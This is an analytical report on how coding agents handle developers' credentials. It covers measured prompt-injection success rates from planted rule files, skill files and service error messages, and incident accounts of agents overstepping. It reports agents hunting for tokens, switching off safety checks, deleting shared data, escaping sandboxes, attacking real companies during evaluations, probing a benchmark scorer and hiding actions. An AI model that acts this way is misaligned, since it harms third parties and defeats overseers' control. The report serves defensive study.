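It is more useful to follow what happens to the secret after the agent encounters it. The agent may only read it, use it within the task, use it beyond the task, or send it out. These are described here as stages, although an agent can skip some. In Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt, the agent read the cloud credentials and sent them out without using them for any task.

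### Repairing a failed deployment

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why the test version of an online shop no longer deploys and fix the problem. The log shows that the hosting service rejected the last upload.

Suppose an agent opens the deployment settings to see which account the upload uses, and finds a token there. It had a good reason to open the file, but reading a secret is riskier for an agent than for most programs because the file's contents become part of the prompt. If the model runs on its maker's servers, the token has now left the laptop, and it may also be in the saved session record. The agent could have avoided this by running the deployment tool and letting the tool load the token.

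Next, the agent corrects a mistake in the settings and runs the deployment tool, which logs in with the token and starts uploading the shop to the test server. This use of the token is within the task, because the developer put it there for such uploads and asked for this one. The upload gets further but fails again because the test account isn't allowed to write to the company's image storage.

The settings file also contains an administrator's token. The agent could use it to give the test account the missing permission, and the deployment would then succeed. Using the token this way would go beyond the task, because the developer asked for a working test site, not for a change in who can write to company storage. A colleague may also have withheld the permission deliberately. The agent would have escalated its privileges by using a more powerful account, even if no outsider was involved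 and no secret left the company. It should report the missing permission and let the developer decide.

It is not always clear whether an agent has used a credential within its task or beyond it. If the first token had allowed changes to the storage permissions, the agent could have made the change without using another credential. The hosting service would have accepted the change, because it checks only the token's permissions, not the developer's instructions. A reviewer would have to compare the service's log with the developer's original request, and reviewers could easily disagree about whether "fix the deployment" covered the change.

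An agent that posts the settings file, including the token, on a public forum to ask for help has sent the secret out, even if it meant no harm. A hijacked agent might send the same file to an attacker because of instructions planted in the log. MITRE catalogues the deliberate version as Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) and notes that the transfer may look like a legitimate email or a change to a document. In either case, a stranger can now use the token without the agent, so closing the session no longer limits the damage and the owner has to revoke the token.

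Defenders may get another chance to notice the theft when an outsider uses the stolen token. MITRE suggests watching for access from new network addresses or applications. This helps much less when the agent itself misuses a token, because it connects from the developer's usual address.

### Scope and lifetime

The damage from a stolen token depends largely on what it permits (its scope) and how long it works (its lifetime). In the example, suppose the first token can only upload to the test server and expires after an hour, while the administrator's token never expires. A thief with the first token could break the test site until the hour is up, but one with the administrator's token could still be deleting customer data months later, unless the company notices and cancels it.

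A short token lifetime helps mainly after the token has left the machine, and even then an automated attack may need only seconds. It does little to restrain the agent, which works while the token is valid and may be able to request another when it expires. A narrow scope limits both the agent and a thief, so it is probably more important than a short lifetime for a coding agent.

A token can also lead to other credentials. Some services issue refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. MITRE warns that a thief who takes a refresh token can keep access after the original access token expires. Red Canary's *Steal application access token* describes how the Shai-Hulud malware used access keys from infected computers to explore cloud accounts and reach longer-lived keys. Even a token that expires in an hour can give an attacker lasting access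 if it can read a vault of permanent passwords.

Other credentials have scope and lifetime too. A password usually works until someone changes it, and an SSH key until someone removes it from the servers that accept it. A session cookie generally carries the user's full permissions on the site and sometimes remains valid for a long time.

MITRE recommends giving each account the fewest permissions it needs and checking those permissions regularly. With a coding agent, a developer can go further by creating a separate token for the task instead of sharing their own. The service's log may then distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's, which the laptop's records often don't.

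In the table, "user" means the developer's ordinary account, without administrator rights.

| Family | Rights needed | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials in files (T1552.001) | User | Access to databases, cloud accounts or other services named in the files |
| Private keys (T1552.004) | User; sometimes also a passphrase | Remote logins, decrypted data or software signed in the developer's name |
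| Shell history (T1552.003) | User | Access to services whose passwords the developer typed in commands |
| Password stores (T1555) | User if the store is open; otherwise its password. Cloud vaults require suitable cloud rights | Access to many accounts at once |
| Application tokens (T1528) | User, for the developer's own tokens | Actions in repositories, cloud accounts and build systems, within the token's scope |
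| Browser sessions (T1539) | Often user, though encryption may protect the cookies | Use of mail, chat or administration pages without a new login |
| Process memory (T1003) | Usually administrator | Credentials of other people who have used the machine |
| Input capture (T1056) | User for a false prompt; often extra permission for keystrokes | Passwords that the computer does not store |
| Cloud metadata service (T1552.005) | Any account on the virtual machine | Use of the machine's own cloud permissions |
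| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) | User, for configuration files on the laptop | Direct access to connected services, outside the tool's restrictions |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) | The connected tool's access | Use of passwords and keys from messages, documents and repositories |
| RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) | Permission to query the document collection | Use of secrets from internal documents, including some the developer could not open |

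## Controlled experiments with hijacked agents

ATT&CK and ATLAS list actions that an agent could take with a developer's access, but they don't show how often an agent would take them for an attacker. Researchers try to measure this by placing harmful instructions where an agent will read them and recording what it does. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

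Published attack success rates range from about 0.1% to 96%. They apply only once an attack has reached the agent, so none of them measures the chance that a given developer's agent will be hijacked. The rates also differ because researchers count different things as success.

### Planted rule files and skill files

Two large studies sort their results by ATT&CK tactic, and both draw on Atomic Red Team, an open library of small tests from the security company Red Canary. Each test carries out one ATT&CK technique so that security teams can check their detection tools.

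Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, used the library to build AIShellJack, a test system with 314 Linux cases covering 70 techniques. They put each harmful instruction into a rule file, an agent configuration file that sets out a project's coding conventions. They chose rule files because developers often copy them from public collections. They then asked the agent to reorganise the project's code according to the rules. The agents were Cursor, a code editor built around AI, and GitHub Copilot in the Visual Studio Code editor. Both could run any command without asking for approval, a setting the team chose partly because many developers use it to save time.

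In Cursor's automatic mode, where the editor picks the model, the agent ran the attacker's command in 66.9% to 84.1% of cases, depending on which of five projects it was working on. Averaged over the projects, the rate was 68.2% for credential access, 71.5% for privilege escalation and 62.7% for persistence. Some gaps between projects are hard to explain. The same 38 privilege-escalation cases succeeded 33 times in each of three projects but only 20 and 17 times in the other two. Liu and colleagues suggest the models' unpredictability may be responsible, but it is difficult to tell because they ran each case only once.

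Attack success also depends on how the planted text presents its instruction. In a smaller test with 20 cases, changing that presentation produced anywhere from 0 to 19 successes, whereas changing the developer's request made little difference (15 to 19). The 68.2% figure comes from a single template, so an attacker using a different one might do better or much worse.

A skill file gives an agent written instructions for a particular kind of job, such as preparing a release. It usually sits in its own folder, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, and the agent loads it when a task seems to call for it. Public registries hold tens of thousands of skills, and developers also copy them between projects. Companies rarely review them as carefully as they review code.

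Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, turned 471 Atomic Red Team commands into 2,826 harmful skills, using six language models to write harmless-sounding descriptions. They tested Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, and Qwen Code, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Both agents had advance approval for every action. Across 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI accepted the harmful instruction in 96.1% of its runs and Qwen Code in 74.0%. Which model had written the description made little difference.

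| Tactic | Cursor, automatic mode (rule files) | Gemini CLI (skill files) | Qwen Code (skill files) | Both skill-file agents together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 62.7% | 93.8% | 60.4% | 77.1% |
| Privilege escalation | 71.5% | 95.5% | 77.7% | 86.6% |
| Credential access | 68.2% | 97.1% | 70.1% | 83.6% |
| Exfiltration (sending data out) | 55.6% | 95.5% | 38.5% | 67.2% |

Cursor and Qwen Code have similar rates for persistence and credential access, but this is probably a coincidence, because the two studies scored success differently. They also categorized cases differently. Liu and colleagues' category totals add up to 382 for each project, more than the 314 cases, so some cases must count under more than one tactic. Yang and colleagues' totals add up to 5,629, the number of runs, so each run counts once.

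This matters most for persistence, which shares several techniques with privilege escalation in ATT&CK. Yang and colleagues list 932 runs under privilege escalation and only 96 under persistence, so they seem to have put most of the shared techniques under privilege escalation. Their 77.1% figure for persistence is therefore a poor guide to scheduled jobs and start-up settings. With so few runs, it also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

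Exfiltration had the lowest rate in both studies. Qwen Code in particular collected secrets much more often than it sent them out. Yang and colleagues think Qwen Code more often treats outside connections as unrelated to a coding task. Gemini CLI showed hardly any such caution.

Few of the attacks failed because the agent recognised them. Agents identified the skill as unsafe in only 1.99% of all runs. In 377 of Qwen Code's 732 other outcomes, the agent never mentioned the harmful step, though it might have reached that step in a longer session. In another 74, it skipped the step as irrelevant to the task. This habit is useful because it works even when the agent doesn't recognise the attack.

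### Agreeing to an action, starting it and completing it

Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent said it would run the harmful command or its output showed that it had. A separate check for actual execution found evidence in only one of the 5,629 runs. They attribute this to the 120-second limit on each run and the sandbox's restricted write access. That is plausible, but it means the 77.1% for persistence measures the agents' willingness, and we don't know how many of them would have left anything working on the machine.

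Even willingness was hard to score. Three language models acted as judges, and their rates for Qwen Code were 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%. Qwen Code often mentioned the harmful step and then moved on without clearly accepting or refusing it. A majority vote gave 71.6%, and a rule for missed statements of intent raised this to 74.0%. One researcher also labelled a sample by hand, which gave an estimate of 70.9%, so the published figure is probably about right as a measure of willingness.

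Liu and colleagues used a stricter test that compared the commands the agent had run with the attacker's command, but they counted partial matches as successes. Two of them checked 339 results by hand and found that the automatic scoring was correct in 99.1% of cases and that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. If that share also holds for credential access, the agent completed the theft in about 61% of cases, rather than the 68.2% scored as successful.

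*Your Harness is Not Secure* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports separately whether agents start a harmful task and whether they complete it. The benchmark came out in October 2025 and has since added newer models. It doesn't test hijacked agents, because the harmful request comes from the user, for example an employee who abuses an agent on a company workstation. But it covers the same ATT&CK tactics and checks the outcome more thoroughly.

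The benchmark has 140 tasks in a network of three Linux machines containing only invented data. The agent could run shell commands on the workstation, which already had login access to other machines. The researchers tested seven agents with nine models. A run counted as started if the agent used at least one tool after reading the request, and as completed if an automatic check found the intended effect. For persistence tasks, the researchers could trigger the installed mechanism from a separate session to see whether it worked.

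On average, the agents started 52.03% of the tasks and completed 29.76%. For attacks with several stages, the figures were 40.11% and 18.68%. The first figure in each pair probably overstates willingness, since an agent that uses a tool to list a folder and then refuses still counts as having started. Agents that started a task but didn't complete it may have decided to stop, lacked a permission or failed because the task was difficult. A more capable model could therefore complete more attacks without being more willing to try.

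Credential access had the highest completion rate of the main tactics, at 56.82%, compared with 30.00% for exfiltration. Luo and colleagues suggest that looking for credentials resembles ordinary information-gathering or a security check. This is consistent with the trouble defenders have distinguishing malicious credential searches from ordinary activity on a developer's machine.

### Instructions from a running service

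Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested instructions that arrive while the agent is working, unlike rule files and skill files, which are in place before it starts. Suppose one team's agent is building a web page that depends on a service another team runs. When the service returns an error, the agent reads the message, so an attacker who controls the service can put instructions in that message. The agent can't ignore error messages, because it needs them to find out what went wrong with the service, but they shouldn't determine what it does with files and keys on the developer's machine.

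The researchers matched ten attacks to ATT&CK techniques and tried them on a small to-do application in four programming languages. They used five models in mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, and nobody approved individual actions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed it, so to steal a login key, for example, the agent had to send the exact fake key to a test address. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%).

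With the commercial products at their default settings, the rate fell to 61.3% for Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Fu and colleagues, those settings let the agents carry out the tested actions without human approval. These figures are averages, and the rate varied widely between attacks, each of which had 15 trials per product.

| Attack | Codex | Claude Code |
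|---|---|---|
| Send out a private login key | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Send out an API key (a token for a web service) | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| Install an untrusted package | 93.3% | 100% |
| Delete the record of the agent's own commands | 100% | 100% |
| Add an attacker's login key | 0% | 0% |
| Loosen a file's permissions | 0% | 0% |

Adding a login key is the clearest persistence technique in the set, and Codex and Claude Code both resisted it completely with the original error message. When the researchers reworded the message but asked for the same action, the attack's success rate rose to 33.3% for Codex and 40.0% for Claude Code, so at least part of the resistance depended on the wording. Both products, especially Codex, were also much less cautious about sending data out than Qwen Code was with skill files.

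Fu and colleagues match the untrusted package to a technique in ATT&CK's start-up family. But developers routinely ask agents to install packages, and a trial counted as a success once the agent installed the package or added it to the project's settings. The trials did not test whether an attacker could use the package to keep access to the machine.

The same researchers also placed identical text in three places, using three of the attacks. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack worked in 8.9% of trials when the text was in a project document, 35.6% when it was in a log and 93.3% when the service returned it in response to the agent's own action. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. The researchers made sure that the agent read the text every time, so the difference must come from how it treated the source, and an agent that is fixing an error is already looking for its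 next step.

In a further test, the hijacked agent copied the harmful instruction into a new project file. Another agent, with no memory of the first session, read the file, followed the instruction and passed it on in the same way. With each of three models, the chain continued through all five steps of the experiment. The attack persisted, in the sense that it influenced later sessions, without any change to the operating system.

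Adding a general warning to the agent's standing instructions did little to stop attacks, which still succeeded in 94.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A strict list of forbidden actions cut this to 6.0%, but the agent then completed only 60.7% of comparable legitimate tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini and the strict list, 11.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 20.7% of the legitimate tasks. A rule against touching credentials or changing permissions forbids these actions even when a legitimate task requires them.

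### A harmful request from the user

The hijacked agents in these experiments had two sets of instructions to compare. If a user asks for tidier code and a rule file contains an instruction to send the project's keys to an unknown server, a model trained to serve its user's intentions can treat the mismatch as a warning.

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise with the emailed prompt, sending out the cloud credentials was part of the task the employee entered, listed among ordinary set-up steps. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic comments that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

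That may be a little generous. Few tasks require sending cloud credentials to an outside address, and a careful contractor might have called the employee to ask. The action itself was therefore suspicious, even though the agent could see no conflict with the user's wishes. The agent also could not have known that the text came from an email.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 96% measures how reliably that prompt worked once someone had run it. The success rate of such emails would also depend on how many employees fall for them. Anthropic's account doesn't name the model version.

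### Attackers who try again

Anthropic gives a far lower figure in the same post. On Agent Red Teaming, a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Adaptive attackers change the attack after earlier attempts fail. The benchmark covers tool-using agents in general. Anthropic tests coding separately, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

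Repeated attempts can turn a small risk into a large one. The technology news site The Decoder reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower observed rate of 63% suggests that some targets are much harder to attack than others, even with repeated attempts.

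Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures, which Anthropic uses to test its models in coding scenarios. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for two versions of Shade. Each version made 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding scenarios. Without Anthropic's optional extra checks on tool results, 2.68% of the older version's attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, compared with 90.93% of the newer version's. Gray Swan had trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks.

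Gray Swan trained both versions on the same scenarios it later used for the test. Real attackers seldom get to practice this way, and many failed attempts might expose them. Anthropic therefore reasonably treats the newer version as a stress test rather than a forecast. Its results still show that a low attack success rate may depend as much on the attacker as on the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a more general Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

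These figures are of little use for comparing companies. VentureBeat surveyed what each developer published for its spring 2026 models and found that OpenAI had tested known attacks on connectors and given a single score, while Google had published no prompt-injection results.

### Why the rates differ

| Test | Where the harmful instruction came from | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
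| Liu and colleagues | An outsider's rule file | The agent ran a matching command | 66.9–84.1% in Cursor's automatic mode |
| Yang and colleagues | An outsider's skill file | The agent said it would run the command, or did so | 96.1% for Gemini CLI, 74.0% for Qwen Code |
| Fu and colleagues | An outsider's running service | The agent completed the action | 61.3% for Codex, 58.7% for Claude Code |
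| Luo and colleagues | The user | The agent completed the action | 29.76% on average |
| Anthropic's exercise | An outsider's text, pasted in by the user | The credentials left the machine | 24 of 25 runs |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, reported by Anthropic | An outsider's text | The prompt injection worked | About 0.1% on one attempt, 5–6% after 100, for Opus 4.7 |

Model version accounts for some of the spread. Newer versions have replaced every Claude, GPT and Gemini model in the four research studies. Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, and Fu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than both of those models. Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 4.7 in May 2026, and Opus 5 followed in July, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

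A newer version isn't always more resistant to attack. In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 against coding attacks with safeguards on. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards, single attempts succeeded 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.46% against Opus 4.7.

The model a developer selects may not be the one that responds. Fable 5.1 passes some security-related requests to Opus 4.8. In the test with the newer version of Shade, Anthropic found that every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through a response from Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

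The product a model runs in can matter as much as the model version. Liu and colleagues measured rates of 76.8% in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 69.1% and 52.2% with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini therefore had the higher rate in Cursor but the lower rate in Copilot. Luo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 completed 62.16% of technique-specific tasks in Cursor's command-line agent but only 39.19% in its editor. A rate for a model alone is therefore of limited use to someone choosing a coding agent.

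The source of the instruction probably explains most of the difference between Anthropic's two figures. In the exercise, the request came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. In Gray Swan's benchmark, it came from outside text, which Anthropic trains its models to distrust. The exercise also repeated a prompt that worked, whereas the benchmark includes many attacks that don't.

Permissions matter most to anyone applying these rates to their own machine. Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues switched approvals off, and in the tests by Fu and colleagues the harmful actions didn't need approval. Developers who must approve each command have a chance to refuse, so the rates should be lower on their machines, though these experiments can't show by how much. The experiments are also a poor test of sandboxes. Fu and colleagues kept the list of authorised login keys in the project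 folder and received the stolen keys at a local address, so an agent could complete both attacks without touching the developer's home folder or contacting the internet.

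## Records of agents overstepping without an attacker

The main evidence on how often coding agents overstep when nobody is attacking them comes from the companies that build the agents, which also use them heavily and record what they do. Experiments with planted instructions can't measure this. Some of the companies' records concern ordinary software work, but the more dramatic ones come from security evaluations, in which the company had told the model to break into something and had switched off its usual safeguards.

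### Ordinary coding work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three incidents from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent took initiative in a way the user hadn't intended.

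Anthropic also adapts some examples from the log to show what its classifier should block. In one, an agent hit a login error during a task and, instead of asking the user, searched environment variables and settings files for another token that might work. In MITRE's terms this is Credentials In Files (T1552.001). Searching for a token this way goes further than coming across one in a file that the task gave the agent a reason to open.

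The other examples have less to do with credentials. An agent whose deployment failed a safety check tried again with the check turned off. Another prepared to post a script on an outside sharing service to get help with debugging. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to a colleague.

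Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake about the consequences, prompt injection, and a misaligned model, typically one with a goal of its own. The company says it doesn't currently see misaligned models in practice. This report uses "misaligned" more broadly than Anthropic does, to include overeager agents.

It is hard to tell how common such actions are. To test its classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It doesn't say how many sessions they came from, and the collection couldn't include actions that nobody noticed.

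In March 2026, OpenAI described a more systematic effort, a monitor for the coding agents its own staff use. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviews each session after it ends. It examines the agent's tool use and written reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* puts the volume monitored at tens of millions of interactions. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic.

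The monitor found agents disguising commands, getting round restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming (secretly working towards a hidden goal) and no motives beyond the original task, such as self-preservation. Its agents were instead too eager to get past obstacles when carrying out users' requests.

One case can't be explained as an attempt to finish the task. An automated program kept asking an agent for the time, and after hundreds of repetitions the agent began replying with instructions for the "user" to follow, including one to delete its own login keys. OpenAI attributed this to confusion. Some readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop, which would be a very small goal of its own. The record doesn't show which explanation is right.

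### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company says it found the model unusually reliable and so gave it more freedom and less supervision than earlier models. In rare cases, however, the model took excessive measures to complete a difficult task a user had set. Anthropic calls these actions reckless, meaning that they ignored safety limits that were either common sense or explicitly stated. The most severe incidents all involved earlier versions of the model, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card.

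Anthropic later recalled that one of Mythos Preview's reckless actions was to search for user credentials through low-level access to running programs. The closest ATT&CK entry is OS Credential Dumping (T1003). This search required more skill than the one in the auto mode example, where the agent looked through ordinary files for much the same purpose.

A test described in *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* is harder to classify. A simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, gaining broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few services. It then took extra steps to publicise what it had done, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The escape resembles Escape to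 Host, but the user had asked for it, though not for the publicity. Perhaps the model was trying to demonstrate its success, in which case it was still trying to complete the task, though in an unwelcome way.

In rare cases, earlier versions also seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic's risk report says the company doesn't believe Mythos Preview has dangerous coherent goals. That may well be right, but concealment counts against the idea that these models simply don't know where the limits are. Anthropic also examined the internal activity of a later model, Mythos 5, and concluded that it was aware its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive as it took them. An agent can therefore know it is overstepping even when it does so for the user's sake.

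### Anthropic's security evaluations

In July 2026 both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security evaluations, not ordinary coding sessions. The models had been told to attack a practice target, so attacking was not in itself a sign of misalignment. They overstepped by attacking real systems outside the exercise.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents across six of them, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment of Irregular, an outside testing company, had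 left the internet accessible.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company and leaked the company's credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.

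An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

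In its July report, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. In its second report, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

In the Mythos 5 case, the model could recognise the real internet, but it had a plan in progress and interpreted what it saw to suit the plan. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real. In the original run, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

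Anthropic also restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned a possibly real target rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

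A reminder about which systems were in scope worked much better when it was recent. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Coding sessions can run for hundreds of turns, so a limit that a developer states at the start may have much less effect by the end. However, Anthropic measured the effect of a reminder's recency only in its hacking exercises.

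Anthropic concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the assigned task, but no goal beyond it. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took similar actions about 30% of the time, but they described the exercise as a simulation in their reasoning, this time correctly.

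### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was much larger. The company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a particular software flaw. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact one another, but they shared an internal store of software packages. They used the store to post messages to one another, and some found flaws in it that let them reach the internet.

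Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 joined the attack.

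Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research computers. On June 26, one agent obtained administrator credentials for the package store, and another used them to create a lasting user account there. On July 19, agents gained full control of an underlying machine by exploiting a publicly known flaw. The same day, in a separate evaluation, agents running on a different internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the store, then obtained tokens for OpenAI's cloud services. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

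These actions fit the older catalogue far better than anything in Anthropic's log of ordinary work does. They include using valid accounts, exploiting flaws, stealing tokens and creating new accounts, much as a human intruder would.

The agents' apparent motive would be strange in a human intruder. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

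| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has passed. For about 60% of the agents, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its code, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully and note that the two motives were often hard to separate, so the exact split is unreliable. The distinction still matters because an agent that knows how to fool the scorer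 can appear to pass any task, while a stolen answer only helps with one.

The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours of setting up the message board. They didn't rely on those answers because they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked another company, partly to learn how to get past a check that OpenAI wasn't using.

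Impossible tasks made this worse. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions, but few held back and none tried to alert a person.

Two earlier episodes from training are more relevant to coding agents because neither task involved hacking. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open, and it tried to break through the package store to reach the internet. In the other episode, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site. The site's interface had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full administrator rights on the machine and used them to change it. Training then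 rewarded the agent because the post was correct. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack.

The hacking exercises only partly explain the July incidents. They account for the choice of targets and some of the skill, but any kind of work can involve an impossible request and a reward for a result that looks right. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers get. That is encouraging, but the figure comes from the same hacking benchmark, not from coding sessions.

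The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, recorded something similar soon afterwards. It gave agents open internet access with some safety filters disabled, and they took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs between July 25 and July 28, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. None caused real-world harm. The findings are useful corroboration because AISI doesn't sell either model.

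### The cases by tactic and motive

| Case | Setting | Closest tactic | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for another token after a login error | Ordinary coding | Credential access | Finishing the task |
| Deletion of shared branches | Ordinary coding | Impact (damage to data or systems) | Finishing the task, as misread |
| Mythos Preview's search for credentials | Testing or internal use | Credential access | Finishing the task |
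| Administrator rights taken to change a post's time | Training | Privilege escalation | Finishing the task |
| Opus 4.7's attack on a real company | Security evaluation | Credential access | Finishing the task |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | Security evaluation | Initial access, then credential access | Finishing the task |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Security evaluation | Credential access and privilege escalation | Mostly learning how the scorer worked |
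| Lasting account in OpenAI's package store | Security evaluation | Persistence | Finishing the task, according to OpenAI |
| Instructions to delete login keys | Internal use | None, as the agent only wrote them | Unclear; perhaps ending the questions |

Credential access is the most common tactic, as one would expect if agents overstep mostly to get past obstacles. A missing permission is an ordinary obstacle, and using another account's token is often the quickest way around it.

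The motives in the table are less certain than the actions because they are inferred largely from the reasoning that models write before they act, which can mislead. When Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript to ask whether real harm was possible, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of cases, and in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that operators wouldn't read.

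### Evidence from the developers themselves

The basic events are probably true, because a company has little reason to invent a story in which its own product breaks into somebody else's computers. The Hugging Face case also has independent support. Hugging Face reported an intrusion before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents, and it had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI later found. There is less independent evidence for Anthropic's July incidents, because the two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Press coverage such as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeats the company's account without confirming it. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that case.

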